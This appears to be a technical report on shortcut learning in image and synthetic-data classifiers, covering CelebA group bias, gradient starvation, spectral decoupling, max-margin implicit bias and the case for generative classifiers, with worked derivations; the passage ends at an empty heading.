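# Why modeling the whole input might protect a classifier from shortcut learning

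## What are shortcut features, and what are the two ways to train a classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a written comment, to one of a fixed set of classes. In machine learning, engineers fit a model to training examples, which are inputs already labeled with the correct class, and then apply it to new inputs. Shortcut learning occurs when the model comes to rely on a feature of the input that goes along with the label in the training examples but has no lasting connection to it. The model then does well on new examples from the same source but badly when circumstances change. One proposed remedy is to train the classifier to model what whole inputs of each class look like, rather than only to tell the classes apart.

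### Blond hair in CelebA

CelebA is a large collection of celebrity photographs with annotations for attributes such as hair color and gender. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it into a test for shortcuts. The classifier has to decide whether the person in the picture is blond, and gender is the feature that may lead it astray. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding such problems without annotations, gives the make-up of the 162,770 training images:

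| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

Blond men make up 0.85% of the images. Ordinary training therefore produces models that treat "male" as evidence for "not blond" (*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, 2022). That inference is right for 98% of the men in the training set, but "female" is much weaker evidence for "blond", since only about a quarter of the women are blond.

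Hair color is the core feature here, meaning that its relation to the label should still hold once the classifier is in use. Gender is a shortcut feature (many papers say "spurious feature"), meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but might not do so afterwards. *DDB* (2025), which uses the same example, defines core features as those that determine the correct label, and spurious features as those that correlate with it mainly because of how the data set happens to be composed. By that definition, hair length is a second shortcut in CelebA, because most of the blond people in it are women with long hair.

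*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the shortcut must carry information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, and must carry none during deployment. Common usage is looser for good reason, since the strict definition excludes some shortcuts. For example, if the hair is plainly visible in every photograph, gender adds no information about hair color, but a model that uses gender to predict hair color is still taking a shortcut.

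Each combination of label and shortcut value defines a group of examples. The majority groups are those in which the shortcut agrees with the label (blond women, and men who are not blond), and the minority groups are those in which it disagrees. These names fit CelebA only loosely, because only one of its minority groups, blond men, is rare. The other, women who are not blond, is the largest of the four groups.

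Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, a standard image network, and trained it in the usual way to minimize the average loss. It reached 94.8% accuracy on the test images overall and 41.1% on the worst group, although it had fitted at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. The test set contains only 180 blond men. If they are the worst group, the network got 106 of them wrong, and those errors lower the average by about half a percentage point. This is why average accuracy is a poor alarm. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that validation and test sets often contain the same correlation as the training set, so a model that depends on it looks good right up to deployment. ("Clever Hans", another name for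 the effect, was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and in fact picked up on cues unrelated to the sums.)

### Shortcuts as decision rules

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues collected failures of this sort from across the field. One network recognized cows on grass but not elsewhere. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

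Geirhos and colleagues describe what these cases share by sorting decision rules according to the tests they pass. Some rules fail on the training data itself. Others fit the training data but fail on fresh examples from the same distribution, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut passes both tests but fails on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training set. The intended solution passes all three.

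In their toy example, they trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. A network could solve this task using at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or location. The network learned location, and once the shapes moved to other corners it did no better than guessing. Nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the intended rule, so whether a network learns that rule depends on the architecture and the training method as much as on the data. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, could not have learned this shortcut.

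Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcut learning partly to discriminative training. They argue that this method picks up any feature that suffices to separate the classes in the available data, without modeling what a realistic example looks like or how its features fit together. In their example, standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Elephants do have that texture, but the networks classify the image as if texture alone defined an elephant.

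### Two losses

A discriminative classifier models p(y|x), the probability of the label y given the input x. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example with correct label y is

−log p(y|x).

With natural logarithms, this loss is 0.69 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 50% and 0.01 when it gives it 99%. The loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 100%. The model uses the photograph to predict the label, but it never has to assign a probability to the photograph itself.

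A generative classifier does exactly that. It models p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and its training loss is

−log p(x|y).

For CelebA this means a model of photographs of blond people and a model of photographs of everyone else, in practice often one network that receives the class as an extra input. Such a model does not yet classify anything. Bayes' rule supplies the missing step:

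p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x).

Here p(y) is the share of class y, which one can count in the training set, and p(x) is the same for every class and so drops out of the comparison. The classifier computes p(x|y) p(y) for each class and chooses the largest. With two classes, +1 and −1, it is convenient to write the comparison as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities:

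log [p(+1|x) / p(−1|x)] = log [p(x|+1) / p(x|−1)] + log [p(+1) / p(−1)].

The classifier predicts +1 when the log-odds are positive and −1 when they are negative. In the CelebA training set, people who are not blond outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1, so a photograph gets the label "blond" only if it is more than 5.7 times as probable under the model of blond people as under the model of people who are not blond.

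Linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier that fits a Gaussian distribution to each class, dates from the 1930s. Li, Kumar and Pathak revived the generative approach in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), arguing that the main obstacle, a lack of good models of images and text, is gone. An autoregressive model, the kind behind chatbots, computes p(x|y) for a text by starting from a marker for class y and multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the marker and the tokens before it. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Its average error when given class y serves as an approximate stand-in for −log p(x|y), so the classifier picks the class with the lowest error.

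### A data set with one shortcut

Photographs make it hard to pin down why a classifier fails. Blond men may differ from the other groups in more than one respect, some labels may be wrong, and nobody can dial the strength of the shortcut up or down. Li and colleagues therefore also study an artificial data set in which every property is a number. The label y is +1 or −1, and each input consists of the following features:

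- one core feature, drawn from a Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation σ
- one shortcut feature, equal to yB with probability ρ and to −yB otherwise
- d noise features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, whatever the label

The training set contains n such examples. Li and colleagues also count the core feature and the shortcut in d, so their d is larger by two. The base values are ρ = 0.9 and σ = 0.15.

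The design goes back to *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which used a core feature, a shortcut and a block of noise features to study why larger models can do worse on minority groups. The shortcut in that paper was Gaussian, centered on +1 or −1. The two-valued shortcut used here matches the one in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020), where the values stand for two possible backgrounds, such as grass and sand behind cows and camels.

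ρ controls how reliable the shortcut is. At ρ = 0.5 it carries no information about the label, and at ρ = 1 the minority groups vanish from the training set. On average n(1 − ρ) training examples contradict the shortcut, which for n = 32 and the base value of ρ is about three.

B controls how large the shortcut is, but not how reliable it is. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a weight w on the shortcut moves the output up or down by wB. With a larger B, a smaller weight has the same effect, which makes the shortcut easier to learn.

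The noise features carry no information about the label, but they let a classifier memorize. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so a classifier can place weight along one training example's noise vector and greatly change its output on that example with little effect on any other. The size of this change depends on the squared length of the noise vector, which is roughly ds². In one comparison, Li and colleagues use 1,024 noise features with s = 0.6. This gives a squared length of about 369, against about 1 for the core feature, and the effect on another example is typically around 3% of the effect on the intended one. Increasing n works against memorization because there are more examples to memorize and more of them contradict the shortcut.

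The remaining parameter, σ, controls how consistently the core feature indicates the label. At σ = 0.15, the class means are +1 and −1, and the midpoint between them is 6.7 standard deviations from each. A classifier that uses only the sign of the core feature errs about once in 76 billion examples and does equally well in all four groups. One that uses only the sign of the shortcut is right 90% of the time on average but has a worst-group accuracy of zero. At σ = 0.6, the core feature alone would mislead in almost 5% of cases, and the shortcut would then be useful as long as ρ stayed the same.

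A classifier doesn't need the shortcut at the base values, which makes them a fair test. Nagarajan and colleagues insist on the same condition. When the core feature is only partly informative, the shortcut can improve predictions, which is enough to explain why a classifier trained to maximize accuracy on the training distribution would use both. The puzzle is why classifiers rely on shortcuts even when the core feature is sufficient.

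### The argument for generative classifiers

Li and colleagues argue that a discriminative classifier can use the shortcut to fit the majority examples correctly and confidently. The loss on those examples then flattens out, leaving little gradient to push the model towards the core feature, an effect called gradient starvation. The model then overfits the remaining minority examples, for which the shortcut is no help. They argue that a generative classifier cannot minimize its loss with a few shortcut features, because its objective requires it to model the entire input. It has to learn the core features along with the shortcuts, so it should receive a better signal throughout training. It should also learn which features agree with the label more consistently and weight them accordingly. Since core features are by definition the ones expected to stay predictive, Li and colleagues expect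 such a classifier to perform better when the distribution shifts.

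## Why does cross-entropy training slow down once an easy feature works?

Li and colleagues' argument begins with gradient starvation, part of which follows directly from the loss formula. It is harder to determine how much gradient starvation explains about real networks.

### How much each example counts

With two classes, let f(x) be the classifier's output, read as the log-odds of class +1. The margin of an example is m = y f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with confidence. In terms of the margin, the cross-entropy loss on one example is

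log(1 + e^(−m)),

also known as the logistic loss. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, and the slope with respect to m is

−e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)) = −1 / (1 + e^m).

For a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x, the gradient with respect to the weights is therefore −yx / (1 + e^m). Each example moves the weights in the direction yx, in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), which is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. The same factor appears in the gradient for a neural network, where the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights replace x.

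An example's weight in the gradient is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Mathematically, the weight never reaches zero. But *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) reports that standard implementations round the gradient for the correct class's output to exactly zero once that output is far enough ahead of the others.

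The factor depends only on the margin, not on which feature produced it. So an example that the model classifies confidently using the shortcut contributes almost nothing to learning the core feature, even if the core feature is plainly present.

### Two features that always agree

The effect is easiest to see in a simplified version of the Gaussian data set, with no noise features, no spread in the core feature (σ = 0) and a shortcut that always matches the label (ρ = 1). The core feature then equals y and the shortcut equals yB. If a linear classifier gives them weights a and b, every example has margin m = a + bB.

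Each step of gradient descent adds η/(1 + e^m) to the core weight a and ηB/(1 + e^m) to the shortcut weight b, where η is the learning rate. Starting from zero, b is always B times a. The margin is then (1 + B²)a, so the core weight at any margin is m/(1 + B²). At a margin of 5 this gives:

| B | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Margin if the shortcut flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shortcut) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
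| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.96 | −4.6 |

With B = 5, the classifier is 99.3% confident on every training example. It is almost as confident in the wrong class when the shortcut points to that class.

With a small learning rate η, training reaches margin m when η times the number of steps equals (m + e^m − 1)/(1 + B²), which is about 5.9 for B = 5 and m = 5. By then, a classifier trained on the core feature alone would have a core weight of 1.65, more than eight times that of the classifier trained on both features. Training longer doesn't help much, since a margin of 10 takes 145 times as long to reach as a margin of 5 and only raises the core weight to 0.38.

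Starvation explains only part of this. The shortcut gets B times the gradient of the core feature from the first step, when the factor is still 0.5 for every example, and this fixes the ratio between the two weights. The factor then shrinks, which keeps both weights from growing. If the slope of the loss never shrank, the core weight would keep growing at its initial rate, but the classifier would rely on the shortcut in exactly the same proportion.

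### Examples that contradict the shortcut

At the base value of ρ = 0.9, one example in ten contradicts the shortcut, and these examples behave differently. Suppose the classifier has so far learned only the shortcut, so that majority examples have margin m and minority examples −m. The majority pulls the shortcut weight up and the minority pulls it down. The two balance when

0.9 / (1 + e^m) = 0.1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

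which happens at e^m = 9, or a margin of about 2.2. A majority example then counts for 0.1 and a minority example for 0.9.

However, both groups pull the core weight up. Their average pull is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 at the start, so the core feature still receives more than a third of its original gradient. In general, this average is 2ρ(1 − ρ), which goes to zero only as the shortcut becomes perfect.

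So a few minority examples are enough to prevent complete starvation, unless the classifier can fit them without the core feature. It can do this by using the noise features to memorize them. Their margins then grow too, and the last large source of gradient for the core feature fades. Li and colleagues' argument depends on both starvation on the majority and memorization of the minority.

### Where the term comes from

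Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way a common feature can limit how well a network learns a rarer one. In their setup, every example of one class contains a first feature and only a fraction also contains a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. They trained a network with one hidden layer until it reached a set confidence on every example of that class. Their theorem limits the network's confidence on an input that contains only the second feature, where chance is 50%. If training stops at 99.99% confidence and 10% of the examples contain the second feature, that confidence is at most 72%. If only 1% contain it, the limit is 52%.

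The factor 1/(1 + e^m) is again the cause. The network can learn the second feature only from examples that contain it, and the first feature has already raised the margin on all those examples. The proof makes strong assumptions, including that each hidden neuron initially responds to only one class.

To test the idea, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs, then trained a standard network to tell them apart. It scored 100% on test images altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones. They concluded that brightness had starved every other feature of gradient. The network clearly depended on brightness, but they didn't measure the gradients. Brightness is also very easy to detect, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a feature's frequency from the effect of its simplicity.

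### A formal definition

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, made the idea precise for very wide networks. The parameters of such a network move so little during training that its output is nearly a linear function of them. Training then amounts to fitting a linear classifier to a matrix with one row per example, which holds the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. Pezeshki and colleagues multiply each row by the example's label and apply a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into perpendicular directions. Their terms are as follows:

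- A feature is one of these directions.
- Its strength sⱼ is the corresponding singular value (no relation to s, the standard deviation of the noise features).
- The response zⱼ is the sum of the margins of all examples, each multiplied by the amount of feature j in that example.

Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

where the star marks the value at the end of training. In words, making feature i stronger lowers the network's final response to feature j.

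This definition concerns where training ends, not how fast it gets there, so it needs an end point. Pezeshki and colleagues provide one by adding weight decay, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared parameters. Without it, the weights on separable data grow forever in the direction of the max-margin solution. That solution is the separating linear classifier with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. At the optimum, the gradient from the examples cancels the gradient of the penalty. The response to feature j then equals sⱼ²/λ times the sum, over examples, of each example's amount of feature j times its factor 1/(1 + e^m). A stronger feature 1 raises the margins of the examples that contain it and shrinks their factors. If those examples also contain feature 2, the response to feature 2 falls.

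Their Theorem 2 proves this for two features with strengths s₁ > s₂, showing that raising s₁ lowers the final response to feature 2. The theorem assumes a linearized network, two classes, weak weight decay, and examples that each contain mostly one feature and a little of the other. The result also held in a numerical check with two data points and much stronger overlap between the features. With s₂ fixed at 2, raising s₁ from 2 to 6 increased the response to feature 1 and reduced it for feature 2.

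The features in this theorem are not necessarily the ones a person would name. In the example where the core feature and the shortcut always agree, yx is (1, B) for every training example, so the decomposition yields a single feature that mixes the two in the ratio 1 to B. With only one feature, the formal definition doesn't count this as one feature starving another, although the core weight ends up tiny.

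Pezeshki and colleagues also demonstrate this without linearization, using a network with 500 hidden units trained on "two moons", two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift opened a narrow straight gap between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. The curved boundary did not return with longer training, the usual regularizers, or a switch to Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update separately.

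### Penalizing confident outputs

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the output itself. The loss on each example becomes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) f(x)².

A network can reduce the loss on a difficult example by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also increases the outputs on all the examples that this feature already classifies well, which increases the penalty. In the linearized analysis, the feature strengths cancel out of the equations, and each example's factor evolves independently of the others.

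The Gaussian data set shows why this can work. Since f(x)² = m², every example now has the same ideal margin, the m that solves 1/(1 + e^m) = λm, which is about 1.63 for λ = 0.1. If σ = 0 and there are no noise features, majority examples have the margin a + bB and minority examples have the margin a − bB. Both margins can equal 1.63 only if the shortcut weight b is zero and the core weight a is 1.63, however large B is.

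This depends on the minority examples. At ρ = 1, the weights keep their ratio of 1 to B, and the penalty only makes them stop growing earlier. If the noise features are present, the classifier can also reach the ideal margin on minority examples by memorizing them, so the shortcut can survive.

Pezeshki and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| | Cross-entropy | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
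| Colored MNIST, training | 91.1% | 70.0% |
| Colored MNIST, test | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, average | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

In Colored MNIST, the classifier has to distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so even a classifier that recognized every digit would score 75%. The digits are red or green, and color agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The penalty's gain on this task is large, but it has two problems as evidence about starvation. First, Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the settings of all methods on the test environment, as is customary for this task, and they caution that the result is only a probe of what the penalty can do. Second, color predicts the training labels better than shape does, so a classifier that maximizes training accuracy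 should rely on color with or without starvation. The task therefore fails Nagarajan and colleagues' condition that the core feature alone be sufficient.

A more informative follow-up test used colored images without a digit. Both networks scored 9.4%, so the penalized network had learned the color too. But it was much less confident in its color-based predictions, and when a digit was present, the digit's shape usually determined the prediction.

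The CelebA experiment used a variant of the penalty that pulls the output towards a target value instead of zero. Each class had its own target and strength, and these four settings were the ones that gave the best worst-group accuracy. Setting them separately also compensates for the scarcity of blond people in the data, and blond men are the group that ordinary training handles worst. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that compensation rather than from decoupling.

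Even with these reservations, spectral decoupling weakens the case for generative classifiers, because a network trained with it is still discriminative. If one extra term in the loss can make a network learn features it would otherwise neglect, then starvation is a reason to change the loss, and modeling the whole input is only one way to do that. It would have to work better than a penalty that takes almost no extra compute.

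### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work supports the mechanism but suggests that others also contribute. The most direct support is a proof in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), which covers a small nonlinear network trained on the logistic loss. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a rule that no linear classifier can express, and the third entry is a shortcut that usually matches the label.

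Early in training, the shortcut and the core feature both grow exponentially, but the shortcut starts far ahead. Once the margins on the majority examples are large, they exponentially suppress the core feature's growth, as the starvation argument predicts. The final network gets nearly all majority examples right and nearly all minority examples wrong, even with roughly enough data to learn the core rule if there were no shortcut.

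This theorem assumes that the share of minority examples shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. When LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with a sufficiently large fixed share, several neurons learned the core feature later in training, while others kept the shortcut. In their analysis of an idealized single neuron, the shortcut levels off at the same balance point as in the Gaussian example (a margin of 2.2 when the minority share is 10%). The core feature then grows at a rate proportional to 2ρ(1 − ρ) and eventually overtakes the shortcut. In this model, starvation therefore delays learning of the core feature, and the length of the delay depends on how many examples contradict the shortcut.

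*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that linearized networks learn the shortcut faster than the core feature early in training if the shortcut is sufficiently strong and frequent by comparison. Starvation cannot explain this head start, because no example has lost much of its weight at that point.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this slowdown can't be the cause. Its theory uses the loss −m, where m is the margin. The slope of this loss is the same at every margin, so each example keeps its full weight throughout training. The data have two informative coordinates, and the best boundary between the classes is bent. Plain gradient descent still aligned every neuron with the first coordinate and produced a straight boundary. A simplified version of Adam, which uses only the sign of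 each gradient, learned both coordinates. In the example with two agreeing features, sign-based updates would raise both weights equally. With B = 5, the core weight at a margin of 5 would then be 0.83, compared with 0.19 under gradient descent.

With real networks, Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam had better worst-group accuracy than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on four benchmarks, including CelebA. This fits poorly with the two-moons experiment, where Adam made no difference, and I would not expect a general rule about optimizers from either result. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer that learns features at more even rates, on digit images with an added pixel that predicts the label. The pixel's brightness corresponds to B. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright.

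Networks also neglect useful features outside artificial data. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on images in which fine texture matters most, such as tissue samples and textiles. Removing the coarsest components, such as shading, from both the training images and the ordinary test images raised accuracy by up to 10%. The networks trained on complete images had therefore failed to use better features that were available to them. Either starvation or a head start would produce this result.

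Networks may also be learning the features they seem to neglect. In a data set by Shah and colleagues (2020), each example joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half is enough to determine the label. They found that networks ignored the photograph completely, since replacing it did not change the predictions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes the top-ranked features inside networks trained on this data set and reports that the networks generally do learn features from the photograph. If so, the gradient was sufficient for the networks to learn these features but not to make their output depend on them.

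### When starvation helps

Starvation is not always harmful. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proposed it as a possible reason neural networks generalize as well as they do, since a network that concentrates on frequent features does not learn the quirks of individual examples. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that it prevents overfitting when the dominant feature in the training data remains reliable at test time.

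In the Gaussian data set, if the core feature is dominant, it soon gives nearly all examples a large margin, which leaves little gradient for memorizing them from their noise features. A training objective that keeps training the model to learn every feature lacks this protection against memorization, because the noise is part of the input too.

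## Would longer training make a cross-entropy classifier use the other features?

Longer training would eventually overcome starvation if the model were approaching a classifier that ignores the shortcut, but too slowly to reach it in practice. It would not help if the classifier that the model is approaching relies on the shortcut. These two explanations of shortcut learning are often merged, but Nagarajan and colleagues separated them for linear classifiers. They trace the slow convergence to a statistical skew (majority examples outnumber minority examples) and the final classifier's reliance on the shortcut to a geometric skew (fitting a few minority examples takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole data set).

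### Where training ends up

On separable data the weights grow forever, but a linear classifier's predictions depend only on their direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the max-margin solution. For small enough steps, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + r(t),

where ŵ is the max-margin solution and the remainder r(t) stays bounded for almost every data set. As log t grows, the remainder matters less and less.

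The same factor that produces starvation causes this. Late in training, it makes almost all of the gradient come from the examples with the smallest margins, known as support vectors. The weight vector becomes a positive combination of these examples, which is the condition that defines the max-margin solution. The starting point and step size do not affect the weight vector's final direction.

The weights turn towards their final direction, the max-margin direction, extremely slowly. After t training steps, the loss shrinks like 1/t, but the distance to that direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly growth in the size of the weights, with a slow rotation towards the max-margin direction. Late training can still be useful. When Soudry and colleagues trained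 a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the validation error fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 8.9% at epoch 4,000, although the training error was already 0.07% by epoch 400.

The theory is less complete for neural networks. Soudry and colleagues' proof covers networks only when a single layer is trained and further conditions hold. Lyu and Li (2020) extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the weights multiplies the output by a power of the scaling factor. According to *Position* (2026), they also observed margins growing steadily in networks trained on digits and small photographs. The optimizer also matters. On a simple data set where gradient descent approached the max-margin direction, Adam's weights still pointed in a different direction after two million epochs.

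### When waiting would work

With no noise features and σ = 0, the Gaussian data set contains only four distinct inputs. The margins are again a + bB for the majority and a − bB for the minority, and the smallest weights that make both margins at least 1 are a = 1 and b = 0. So the max-margin solution puts no weight on the shortcut, even if ρ is 0.99.

Nagarajan and colleagues nevertheless found that gradient descent seemed to get stuck on this data set, with the shortcut's share of the weights leveling off at a value that rose with ρ. The reason is again the balance between the two groups' pulls on the shortcut weight. With the loss e^(−margin), which the logistic loss approaches at large margins, they cancel when

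ρe^(−(a + bB)) = (1 − ρ)e^(−(a − bB)),

which gives bB = ½ ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), or about 1.1 at ρ = 0.9. The shortcut's contribution stays at that level while the core weight keeps growing with the logarithm of time. The core feature counts for ten times as much as the shortcut when the learning rate times the number of steps is about 100,000. For twenty times as much, that product has to reach about 6 billion. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same 1/log t decay for a wider class of data sets in which the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut.

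On this data set the delay does little harm, because the core feature comes to outweigh the shortcut early in training, after which the classifier is correct in all four groups. The weight remaining on the shortcut becomes a problem if the shortcut grows larger after deployment, or if the core feature outweighs it by so little that other features can change the prediction.

To look for the same effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. They then duplicated the first set until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Networks trained on this unbalanced set depended more on the shortcut than networks trained without the duplicates, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Duplicates add no new constraints and don't change the max-margin solution,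 so the difference must come from the path that training takes.

### Memorization changes the destination

Noise features make a different solution cheap. The max-margin solution minimizes the sum of the squared weights, so one can compare strategies by what they cost in that sum. Take n = 32 training examples, 1,024 noise features with s² = 0.36, and a shortcut with B = 5:

- Using only the core feature takes a weight of 1, at a cost of 1.
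- Using only the shortcut takes a weight of 1/5, at a cost of 0.04. This leaves the three or so minority examples at a margin of −1. Raising one of them to +1 through its own noise vector costs 2²/(ds²), or about 0.011, so the total is about 0.07.

Memorizing all 32 examples and using neither feature would require weights of size 0.087, and the best mixture of core feature and memorization requires 0.080. Using the shortcut and memorizing a few exceptions requires smaller weights than any of these. Increasing B reduces the weight needed for the shortcut, and longer noise vectors reduce the weight needed to memorize the exceptions.

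Sagawa and colleagues made this argument for a noisy core feature in their 2020 paper on overparameterization. A classifier that relies on such a feature has to memorize a fixed fraction of all examples, whereas one that relies on a clean shortcut has to memorize only the minority. Their theorem assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example and a core feature with σ of at least 1. With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier then misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. Without noise features, a classifier trained with extra weight on the minority misclassifies less than a quarter of its worst group.

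Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues also help distinguish the two explanations. If slow learning were the whole problem, giving the minority groups more weight in the loss should fix it, because the groups' pulls on the shortcut weight would then be equal from the start. But reweighting leaves the max-margin solution unchanged, since every example must still reach a margin of 1, whereas discarding majority examples changes it. On CelebA, large networks trained with reweighting got more than 60% of the worst group wrong, despite fitting the training set perfectly. When the researchers instead cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the images, a large network's worst-group error was 15.1%. This is what one would expect if the final solution were at fault, although the theory behind this prediction covers linear models.

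This theorem doesn't explain failures where the core feature is sufficient, and Nagarajan and colleagues filled that gap. They observed that fitting more examples with a max-margin classifier takes larger weights, even without a shortcut. They measured this on digits and CIFAR-10 and took it as given, suspecting that larger samples include more hard examples. Let W be the length of the smallest weight vector that fits all the examples without the shortcut, and W′ the length of the smallest one that fits just the minority. At B = 1, they prove that the shortcut weight lies between

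1 − 2√(W′/W) and W/W′ − 1.

As the minority shrinks, W′/W goes to zero and the lower bound approaches 1. The bounds are informative at such extremes but loose in between. For the running example with n = 32 and B = 1, they put the shortcut weight between −0.15 and 2.0.

### A formula for the running example

The Gaussian data set is simple enough that the weights can be calculated almost exactly. The formula below was derived for this report and does not come from any of these papers. It assumes that σ is close to 0, that the noise vectors of different examples are perpendicular, and that every training example has a margin of exactly 1.

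The noise features have to supply whatever margin the core feature and the shortcut leave missing, which is 1 − a − bB for a majority example and 1 − a + bB for a minority example. Supplying an amount q to one example costs q²/(ds²). The sum of squared weights is therefore

a² + b² + (n/ds²) [ρ(1 − a − bB)² + (1 − ρ)(1 − a + bB)²].

Let κ = ds²/n, which measures how cheap memorization is, and let m = 2ρ − 1. (In this formula m is the correlation between the shortcut's sign and the label, not a margin.) The bracket then equals (1 − a)² + b²B² − 2m(1 − a)bB. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives

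κa = (1 − a) − mbB

(κ + B²)b = mB(1 − a).

Substituting the second equation into the first yields κa = (1 − a)(κ + (1 − m²)B²)/(κ + B²), and dividing b by a leaves

b/a = mBκ / (κ + (1 − m²)B²).

The ratio behaves as expected in the limiting cases. If the shortcut always agrees with the label, m = 1 and the ratio is B, as in the example with two agreeing features. As memorization becomes arbitrarily hard, κ and the ratio both go to zero, as with the four inputs above. As memorization becomes arbitrarily easy, the ratio approaches mB, the ratio of the two weights after the first step of gradient descent, because the classifier never has to change the initial balance between them.

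The assumption about margins also holds. At the solution, every example needs a positive contribution from its noise vector, so none exceeds the required margin. The other two assumptions introduce some error. Setting σ to 0.15 raises the ratio by only 0.2%, but the small overlaps between noise vectors add up over 32 examples, typically to about 17% of an example's own noise contribution.

For n = 32, d = 1,024 and s² = 0.36, κ is 11.5. The same calculation gives the size of the noise weights, and from these one can estimate the accuracy on new examples:

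| B | Shortcut weight ÷ core weight | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 81% | 54% | 78% |
| 2 | 1.42 | 97% | 19% | 89% |

The shortcut outweighs the core feature on minority examples when bB is larger than a, which happens once B exceeds about 1.14. At B = 1, the shortcut contributes 0.78 times as much as the core feature. At B = 2, it contributes 2.8 times as much, and the classifier gets most minority examples wrong. Longer training would not change this, because training converges to these weights.

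More data would help, since κ falls as n grows. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that logistic regression puts substantial weight on the shortcut until it has thousands of training examples.

Average accuracy nevertheless rises with B. The core feature alone could classify almost perfectly, but with 32 examples the classifier gives it so little weight that noise outweighs it. A strong shortcut makes up for much of the lost accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, where relying on a shortcut can reduce the test loss as long as the test data come from the training distribution.

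### Shortcuts with more examples than weights

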